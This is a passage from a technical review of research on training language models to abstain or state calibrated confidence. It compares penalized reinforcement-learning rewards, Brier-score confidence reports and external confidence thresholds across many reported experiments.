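Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation restores the intended penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response earns the same reward doesn't help much either. When the model answers only 0.1% of the time, about 99% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals and produce no update. Che and colleagues show that replacing these groups makes each update larger but requires generating more responses, so the expected effect of the reward per generated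 response stays the same.

### Simulations and language models

In their simulations, Che and colleagues used questions with a p of either 0.9 or 0.2 and a noisy signal of which value each question had. The model initially answered about 88% of the questions. The table shows coverage at L = 4.5 after 10,000 units of training time. The last column shows their proposed alternative, a trained confidence report with an external threshold.

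| Quality of the signal | Coverage under the best strategy | Coverage after training with the penalty | Coverage with a trained report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

At L = 1, the average p of 0.55 was above the threshold of 0.5, and neither method collapsed.

Total refusal alone doesn't show that a real model has this failure. The Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained with a threshold of 0.65 got fewer than half of the MedMCQA questions right before training and declined all of them afterward. With accuracy that far below the threshold, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should refuse everything. To show a collapse, researchers have to find questions that the model refuses but could reliably answer.

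Che and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the trivia questions in their training set, 80% were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its answer rate directly from the symbols' probabilities. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization couldn't have caused the result.

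In all three runs, the model learned to refuse questions it could still answer. On 500 easy questions that the researchers kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. They sampled 256 forced answers per question at several points in training. For 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions in the three runs, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy stayed above the threshold throughout.

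A control run shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradients from the reward and the gate's KL penalty had practically disappeared, as the theory predicts. The reward gradient was zero on a test batch, and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

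Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. Its median answer rate on easy questions stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 100% between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean recovered only to 65%, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. This fits the predicted late escape, but a single run can't show how long the collapse usually lasts.

The proof covers only part of what happens in a real language model because it assumes that separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals. An ordinary transformer uses the same weights for both. The experiments suggest that the collapse doesn't depend on this assumption, but they all used Qwen2.5 models, and the researchers chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose points.

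That condition may be common. Che and colleagues point out that only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience when it launched with a penalty of L = 1. But developers choose their training questions, so they can include more that the model gets right. This may be why TruthRL avoided the collapse. With retrieved documents, Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong before training, so at L = 1 it wasn't losing points overall.

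### Ordinary refusals and a different reward

Refusals in ordinary text can spread in a similar way. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions with the same rewards as TruthRL (+1, 0 and −1). Early in training, refusals increased rapidly while accuracy fell, and models often ended up refusing everything. The researchers call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to the many groups that contain only errors and refusals, where a refusal always gets an above-average reward.

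The models in their main comparison had not collapsed completely. On Natural Questions, the training set's benchmark, Llama got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, and declined the rest. Qwen declined 83.0% and got 11.9% right, compared with 37.0% after training for accuracy alone.

Gao and colleagues changed the reward so that a refusal earns +1 only if every answer in the group is wrong. Otherwise it earns −1, the same as an error. At first, they also trained on some of the questions for accuracy alone, to keep the model from refusing too much before its answers had improved. Llama then answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. About 60% of the additional answers were correct, so the original version had refused too often for a threshold of 0.5. But the new reward doesn't let an operator choose the threshold. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group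 of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing a correct answer, in which case a refusal is penalized as an error.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, avoided the collapse with a different reward. Their models chose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system before attempting an answer. The researchers had already tested each model five times on every problem, and they gave a choice +1 if it matched the result and −1 if it didn't. Delegating a problem the model could solve therefore brought the same penalty as attempting one it couldn't. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B made the right choice 87.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning left the models' average problem-solving ability intact. Supervised fine-tuning on the labels alone preserved on average only 34% of the models' original performance in mathematics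 and 20% in science.

### Why an honest probability scores best

The confidence report that Che and colleagues propose removes refusal from training altogether, because the model answers every question and only the external threshold withholds answers. During training, the Brier rule penalizes the squared gap between the reported probability c and the outcome. Take the draft about Rømer's death, and suppose its chance of being correct really is 0.6:

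| Reported probability | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Reporting 0.6 gives the lowest average penalty. In general,

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report affects only the term (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p. This makes the scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gets a better average score than any other report.

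The slope of the penalty is 2(c − p), without the factor s′(v), so the push toward an honest report weakens only as the report approaches the true probability. Every inaccurate report therefore produces a training signal, which prevents the collapse. Che and colleagues tested a version in which the score stayed constant for all reports below the threshold. The training signal vanished for those reports, and some of the learned reports got stuck at the threshold.

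The Brier rule alone would encourage bad answers. If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.3 but zero at p = 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a probability of zero. Training therefore needs a separate reward for correctness. If a correct answer earns a bonus of 1, the average reward with honest reports is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer more likely to be right always earns more. At p = 0, however, a tiny improvement in accuracy has almost no effect on this reward, so Che and colleagues recommend a bonus above 1. They used 2 in their experiments.

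With this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's coverage at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% across three runs, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run of the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. A small linear probe on the model's activations produced the probability, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### Teaching a model to write its confidence

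Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write a probability after its answer. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. They prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, wouldn't work with the same reward for correctness. If the model's best answer had a 0.3 chance of being correct, giving it with an honest report would earn an expected 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

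The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of these paragraphs equally often, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The comparison model was rewarded only for correct answers. The last three columns give averages over six other data sets.

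| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
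| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the comparison model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72. An operator who recalibrated those probabilities on HotpotQA questions might therefore do as well with an external threshold on the ordinary model. The trained report had a clearer advantage on other data sets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the best alternative's was 0.60. But its calibration error there was 0.21, so an operator couldn't safely set the cut-off at t without checking it on similar questions.

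In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), Puri says that with ordinary reinforcement learning "the models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." In the table, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other data sets, so only the second result supports this claim.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the comparison model to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

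The results on mathematics were less favorable. The Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the confidence report's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of uncertainty analysis raised the report's AUROC to 0.78 too, but reduced accuracy on data sets outside mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step.

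### Normalization can also distort the report

Group normalization can make trained reports overconfident. Suppose two responses give the same answer, which has a 70% chance of being correct, but report probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The Brier penalty for the higher report is 0.08 lower if the answer is correct and 0.32 higher if it is wrong. On average, the report of 0.7 has the lower penalty, because 0.3 × 0.32 is greater than 0.7 × 0.08. But dividing by the standard deviation of this group of two makes both differences equally large. Training then favors the higher report, because the answer is correct more often than not.

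Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, measured this effect by training Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. They used a logarithmic score, and their calculations show a similar bias for the Brier rule. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, with about the same accuracy. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training models to forecast events, proves that the distortion can also make reports too cautious, depending on how widely the scores vary for each outcome. It therefore leaves out the division.

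### Training for the ranking itself

An operator who tunes the cut-off on graded questions needs confidence scores that rank answers well more than calibrated probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its reward on AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The method pools 1,536 responses to different questions, sorts them from least to most confident by their stated confidence, and gives each a weight that increases with its rank. The reward is this weight, made negative if the answer is wrong. In a pool of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for an error is about eight times larger for the most confident response than for the least confident one.

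They compared this reward with the two used by Damani and colleagues, again training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Lower AURC is better.

| Training reward | AURC on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AURC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
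| Confidence rank | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

The model trained on ranks had the best AURC, although its calibration was worse. It was about as accurate as the others when it answered every question, so the gain came mainly from better ranking. The advantage was smaller after training on mathematics, with an AURC of 0.24 compared with 0.26 for the Brier version.

Luo and colleagues also report that their model has a larger gap in average confidence between correct and wrong answers than the Brier version. Its average confidence was 0.89 on correct answers and 0.52 on wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for the Brier version. This gap is weaker evidence than the AURC, because multiplying every confidence by the same number changes the gap without changing the ranking.

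The reward has a weakness at strict thresholds. A response with probability p of being correct earns its weight times 2p − 1 on average. The model can therefore earn more by stating a higher confidence whenever p is above 0.5, whether p is 0.6 or 0.95. This may push many answers toward a stated confidence of 1, where a cut-off can no longer separate them.

Confidence cut-offs can leave a model answering very few questions. Luo and colleagues chose cut-offs on one set of medical exam questions from MedQA, aiming for 75% accuracy, and applied them to 1,273 others. Their model needed a cut-off of 1.0, the highest possible, and answered 3.0% of the questions with 78.9% accuracy. The Brier version answered 1.4% with 72.2% accuracy. That is about 38 and 18 answers, too few to show which model is more reliable at this accuracy target.

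## Direct comparisons of external thresholds and trained abstention

Training a model to abstain also changes its answers, so a fair comparison with an external threshold has to start both methods from the same model. Two groups published such comparisons in October 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three open models in several ways and compared the results at matched coverage. Terven and colleagues compared twelve reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-14B with a separate model that learned which answers to release. (Junwei Zhang led the three-model study; a different Zhang led the work on R-Tuning.)

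### Why single scores mislead

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither the share of questions answered wrongly nor the share answered correctly shows which model abstains better. The second model might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

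Combining correct answers and errors into one score doesn't help, because any such score has to assign a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, and the share of wrong answers counts it as a correct answer. The score used for TruthRL, correct answers minus wrong ones, values it halfway between the two. If each error loses L points, the second model in the example scores higher when L is below about 8.4, and the cautious model scores higher when L is above that.

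Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for accuracy alone and tested it on four question sets without retrieved documents. On average, correct answers rose from 22.7% to 28.6% of questions, and wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6%. Wrong answers increased because the model answered 99% of the questions, up from 84%. Its risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, fell slightly from 73% to 71%, even though the increase in wrong answers makes it seem to hallucinate more.

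A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by answering fewer of them. *UCPO* (2026), which adjusts the training signal for abstention as training proceeds, reports that this accuracy rose from 72.0% to 79.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 76.9% to 87.1% for Qwen3-32B. Without knowing what share of questions the models answered, we can't tell from these gains whether they chose well which questions to refuse.

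### Splitting risk into answering and distinguishing

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, separately on three sets of short factual questions: Natural Questions (NQ), PopQA and TriviaQA. They gave the models no documents. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, they counted how many questions the trained model answered, then released the same number of the other system's most confident answers.

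With its standard reward of zero for abstaining, TruthRL had a lower average risk (26.9%) than a semantic entropy threshold applied to the starting model's answers at the same coverage (31.3%).

At fixed coverage, a method can lower risk by giving fewer wrong answers or by making better choices about which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call these answering ability and distinguishing ability, and separate them exactly. If r₀ is the starting model's error rate and c is the coverage, then

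risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

A is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong.

The counts below are for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions. They are per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published percentages and rounded. The starting model got 398 wrong, and every method declined to answer 273.

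| Method | Declined, originally wrong | Declined, originally right | Net errors corrected | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 119 | 154 | 0 | 278 | 38.3% |
| P(True) | 206 | 67 | 0 | 192 | 26.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 237 | 36 | 0 | 161 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 235 | 38 | 45 | 118 | 16.2% |

Semantic entropy withheld two more wrong answers than TruthRL did, but TruthRL still left 43 fewer errors because its training had corrected a net 45 answers. TruthRL looks far better than the log-probability at choosing when to abstain, mostly because the log-probability is a weak score.

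The pattern held across the nine combinations. On average, the starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy, 74.8% using P(True) and 59.5% using the log-probability. Declining questions at random would have averaged about 55%. Semantic entropy did better than TruthRL in six combinations, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. TruthRL's training improved the answers in all nine combinations, by an average of 5.1 points on measure A.

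The log-probability did little better than chance, perhaps because the models reasoned before answering. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) explain in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that the likelihood of a final answer then depends heavily on the reasoning before it. For example, a model that has reached the wrong year in its reasoning can give that year a very high probability when it writes the answer.

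Semantic entropy tied with TruthRL but needs ten additional answers per question. That extra computation does not appear necessary to match TruthRL, because the published risks imply that a simple probe on the starting model also reached about 85% without additional answers.

Wei and colleagues attributed TruthRL's gains to the model getting better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. The comparison doesn't refute this, since TruthRL's refusals were much better than random. But an external score could find errors just as well in a model not trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers studying classifiers had similarly concluded that gains from learning to reject inputs can come from a stronger classifier.

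The formula is exact, but it scores TruthRL's refusals against the starting model's answers. Suppose the starting model gave the right year for Rømer's death but the trained model no longer can. Declining the question would be sensible, but the formula counts it as a mistake. And if the trained model answers a question that the starting model got wrong, the formula credits only its answering ability, although the model also had to decide that it could answer. The near-tie is therefore good evidence that the two methods decline equally suitable questions, but weaker evidence about what the model learned about itself in training.

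### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could get those answers by training for accuracy, then use a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained the model on the same questions and with the same reinforcement-learning method as TruthRL, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They then withheld the trained model's low-confidence answers, measuring confidence with either semantic entropy or a probe fitted to that model.

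The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations. Each row uses the coverage of the trained method named in it.

| Trained abstention | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, r = 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
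| TruthRL, r = −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. TAPS with a probe had an average risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's.

The conditions of this test may have put UCPO at a disadvantage. On PopQA, the UCPO version of Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those wrong, compared with 52% for a threshold on the starting model. UCPO's rule produces no training signal unless a group of responses includes both a correct and an incorrect answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled only five responses per question, and the starting model got more than three quarters of PopQA wrong, so UCPO probably got no training signal from many of the groups.

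TAPS had a much smaller advantage over TruthRL. Its average risk with a probe was 1.5 points lower, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. Nine of those wins came from Qwen3-8B, where its average risk was 5.1 points lower. On the two models that aren't built for reasoning, it won 8 of 18 comparisons and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, its average risk on those two models was 0.9 points higher.

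The 27 comparisons also provide less evidence than 27 independent comparisons would, because the three versions of TruthRL had similar coverage and Zhang and colleagues compared them with the same TAPS models. On NQ, each risk near 40% comes from at most about 1,800 answers, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of more than one percentage point. The results support the conclusion that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL. Determining whether it is better for reasoning models in general would require testing more than one of them.

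Automatic grading adds some uncertainty. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded the test answers. It agreed with human graders on 91% of 300 outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it denied credit to a correct answer. It made this mistake on 8 of 100 outputs from the starting models, 9 of 100 from the accuracy-trained models and 8 of 100 from TruthRL. These rates are too similar to easily explain the gaps of eight or nine points, but a small difference between them could matter for a gap of 1.5 points.

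Zhang and colleagues also left out every question on which any compared method produced an invalid output, such as endless repetition. They found these failures mostly in the starting models, so a threshold on one of those models would do somewhat worse in practice than in the table.

### What accuracy training does to confidence

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination. It also lowered the risk of the external threshold in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points. All nine exceptions used semantic entropy.

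The largest exception was Qwen2.5-7B on NQ at a coverage of 14.7%. With semantic entropy, the risk rose from 19.8% before accuracy training to 36.9% afterward. With a probe refitted after training, the risk fell from 28.2% to 23.8%. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so its samples may agree more often even when they are wrong. If many answers tie at an entropy of zero, semantic entropy can't pick out the best 15% of them.

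Training Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy often substantially lowered the AUROC of the log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy, especially on NQ and TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC changed much less, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to each new version of the model. A developer who updates an answering model therefore can't assume that the old confidence score still works, and fitting a new probe requires newly graded answers.

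Better answers often made up for the weaker ranking. Accuracy training reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score. The loss on NQ occurred at the low-coverage end of that curve, so an operator who needs very few errors still has reason to check there.

### Twelve training runs against a learned selector

Terven and colleagues asked whether a developer with limited computing power should train the answering model or train something else to check its answers. They tested four reinforcement-learning recipes on Qwen3-14B, running each three times. The prompt stated a threshold t, and the reward followed the (1 − t, 0, −t) rule.

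Recipe A compared responses to a question in groups of four, and B in groups of eight. Both used one threshold per question. C also used groups of eight but trained on each question at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. D used the same prompts as C but always calculated the reward with a threshold of 0.75, which tests whether the reward needs to match the stated threshold.

To train the selector, Terven and colleagues had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and labeled each answer correct or wrong. They compared the selector with the calibrated filter described earlier, which uses the original model's P(True) score, and calibrated both on the same held-out questions.

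Every method was tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement-learning runs. The scores below are per-question averages over both thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Recipe A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
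| Recipe B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Recipe C | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Recipe D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. It scored 0.018 points more per question (99% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.026), and it scored higher in all three runs. The researchers also fitted a new formula to the original P(True) scores using the selector's training labels. This didn't improve the filter, so the selector must have learned something from the questions and answers that the P(True) scores didn't contain.

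Almost all of the extra coverage came at t = 0.85, where the filter released only two of the 2,000 answers and the selector released about 21%, with a risk of 11.3%. At t = 0.65, both answered around 40% of the questions, but the risk was 23.0% with the filter and 16.2% with the selector. Since coverage was nearly the same, the lower risk shows that the selector ranked the answers better.

Recipe B happened to have almost the same average coverage as the selector, 31.0% against 30.9%, but its risk was 11 points higher. This favors the selector under these training budgets. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally worse, because each run used only 504 questions and about 12,000 generated responses. Zhang and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions for TruthRL, with five responses per question and eight passes through the data, or about 400,000 responses.

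The differences between the recipes were inconclusive. Matching the reward to the stated threshold, for instance, raised the average score by 0.036 points, but the three runs gave +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019, and the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to +0.084. The selector also took less time to train. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, plus less than two hours to prepare its examples and those for the filters, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours.

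On NQ-Open, a version of NQ, every method scored below a system that always abstains. The selector still ranked answers better than the original score did, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. It scored poorly because it was calibrated on TriviaQA. Only about 66% of the answers it gave a probability above 0.85 counted as correct.

Some of those "errors" were correct answers that didn't exactly match any on the list of accepted answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and one human annotator. Of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 were correct. The sample wasn't representative, so this proportion doesn't give the grading's overall error rate. After these grades were corrected, the selector kept almost all of its advantage on TriviaQA, and its NQ-Open score rose from −0.012 to −0.004. Since most answers weren't reviewed, its true NQ-Open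 score could be above zero.

### With and without a penalty for errors

An earlier experiment by the same researchers tested more directly whether accuracy grading teaches models to guess. They trained some copies of three models with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for errors and abstentions, and other copies with the penalized reward. They then tested all the copies on 2,000 new questions from each set, scoring the responses with penalties at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80.

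| Model | TriviaQA, accuracy reward | TriviaQA, penalized reward | NQ, accuracy reward | NQ, penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.136 | −0.004 | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.371 | −0.034 | −0.498 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.133 | +0.034 | −0.347 | −0.037 |

The penalty improved the score in all six cases. A model that answered every question would score its accuracy minus 0.7 on this test, so a score of −0.347 matches answering everything and getting about 35% right. This fits the prediction that accuracy rewards encourage guessing even when errors are penalized.

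But a score just below zero can also come from a model that answers almost nothing. Only Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA did better than always abstaining, and Terven and colleagues couldn't show that it beat the calibrated filter there. The experiment shows that a penalty in training prevents large losses, but preventing them is easier than learning which questions to answer.

The penalty also has no direct effect when the model never abstains. In the later experiment, training compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. Suppose the model gives eight answers, two of them correct. At t = 0.65, correct answers earn 0.35 and wrong ones −0.65. For each correct answer, the other seven average −0.51, a difference of 0.86. At t = 0.85, every reward is 0.2 lower, so the difference is still 0.86. The threshold cancels out, and the training signal is the same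 as with an accuracy reward.

A single abstention in the group restores the penalty's effect. If one of the wrong answers becomes "IDK", two of the other seven responses are correct. The abstention then earns more than their average by t − 2/7, which is 0.36 at t = 0.65 and 0.56 at t = 0.85, so a higher threshold now encourages abstention more strongly. Terven and colleagues consider the penalty's cancellation one possible difficulty for their training runs, but they didn't establish that it caused the inconsistent results.

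### Changing coverage after training

Different uses call for different levels of caution. Rodriguez and Rohrbach give the example of a coding agent, which can accept less certain work if later tests will catch errors. An assistant that describes images to blind users can act only on confident answers. They argue that a model trained directly to abstain can't adapt to such differences, while a confidence score lets an operator serve both uses with one model.

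Developers could instead train a separate model for each use by changing the reward for abstaining, but this worked poorly for Zhang and colleagues. They trained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, where coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward increased, although a higher reward was meant to make the model answer fewer questions.

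Another test with Qwen2.5-7B also used abstention rewards of r = −1 and r = −0.9. At −1, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising r further changed it little. A reward of −0.9 implies a confidence threshold of only 0.05, so the model should have declined only questions it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly.

Group normalization is a likely cause. In a group of five responses with three wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention earns one point more than an error when r = 0, but only 0.1 more when r = −0.9. The standard deviation is also ten times smaller in the second case, so the abstentions get a normalized reward of 1.22 both times. r matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions. At r = −1, errors and abstentions earn the same and the push toward abstaining disappears, which would explain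 the sudden change between −1 and −0.9.

The reward sometimes has a larger effect. In Wei and colleagues' own runs on CRAG, with retrieved documents, Llama's coverage ranged from about 85% down to 66% across the same three rewards. A developer may therefore be able to train several levels of caution, but can't assume that a reward will produce the level it implies.

Stating the threshold in the prompt gave little control either. Terven and colleagues asked the same 200 TriviaQA questions at several thresholds:

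| Stated threshold | Original model: coverage / risk | Recipe C: coverage / risk | Learned selector: coverage / risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0% / 44.2% | 29.8% / 26.8% | 45.7% / 16.1% |
| 0.75 | 78.0% / 44.2% | 30.3% / 27.5% | 33.5% / 10.9% |
| 0.90 | 75.5% / 43.0% | 26.5% / 23.9% | 10.3% / 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 75.0% / 43.3% | 24.5% / 24.5% | 1.3% / 0% |

The selector's coverage and risk both fell steadily as the threshold rose. The Recipe C model was trained with different thresholds, yet about a quarter of its answers were wrong even when it was prompted to answer only if it was more than 95% sure.

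An operator can add an external threshold to a model that already abstains, but this can only make the model more cautious, because the threshold can't recover answers to questions the model declined. Zhang and colleagues tried this by fitting a probe to the answers of TruthRL's Qwen3-8B. On NQ and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better than TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS did better near TruthRL's original coverage. On TriviaQA, the two performed almost the same.

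This flexibility requires the system to write and score a draft even when it will withhold it, and a trained scorer may not work on new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same question set, so their results don't show whether a scorer works on new subjects. Rodriguez and Rohrbach did test this, with a separate classifier and two kinds of confidence report on Qwen2.5-7B. One kind used the Brier reward described earlier, and the other used their own method, CARE. CARE pools 384 answers to 12 questions and finds the confidence cut-offs that would keep the pool within several error limits. It then rewards the model for placing correct answers above these cut-offs and wrong ones below.

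The table shows the largest share of questions each system could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. The figures are optimistic because each cut-off was chosen using the graded test answers.

| Source of confidence | Trained on math: math | Other subjects | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 33.6% | 1.5% | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Report, Brier reward | 0.8% | 4.9% | 34.7% | 12.3% |
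| Report, CARE | 42.4% | 15.9% | 74.7% | 23.6% |

At this error limit, the classifier trained on math was nearly useless on other subjects, while the CARE report kept more than a third of its coverage. Having the answering model judge its own answers may therefore help when the questions change, and the operator can still adjust the cut-off.

Coverage at the 5% error limit exaggerates some of the differences. Models trained with the Brier reward mostly stated round confidences such as 0.8 or 0.9, so many answers tied. If even slightly more than 5% of the answers in the top group are wrong, coverage is zero, however well the model ranks the rest. For models trained on math and tested on other subjects, the areas under the full risk-coverage curve were almost equal with the Brier reward (0.387) and CARE (0.377), while the classifier's was 0.452. The gain from CARE also varied by model. The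 smaller Gemma 4 E2B, trained on HotpotQA with CARE, could answer 5.0% of questions from other data sets within the 5% limit, compared with 7.8% when trained with the Brier reward.

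## Experiments on stated penalties and on the confidence signal inside models

Terven and colleagues gained little control over Qwen3-14B by stating a threshold in the prompt. Stronger models might be able to follow such an instruction without special training. Several groups have tested this by telling models how errors and abstentions are scored, and others have looked inside models for the signal that triggers a refusal to answer.

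### Four frontier models and an open rubric

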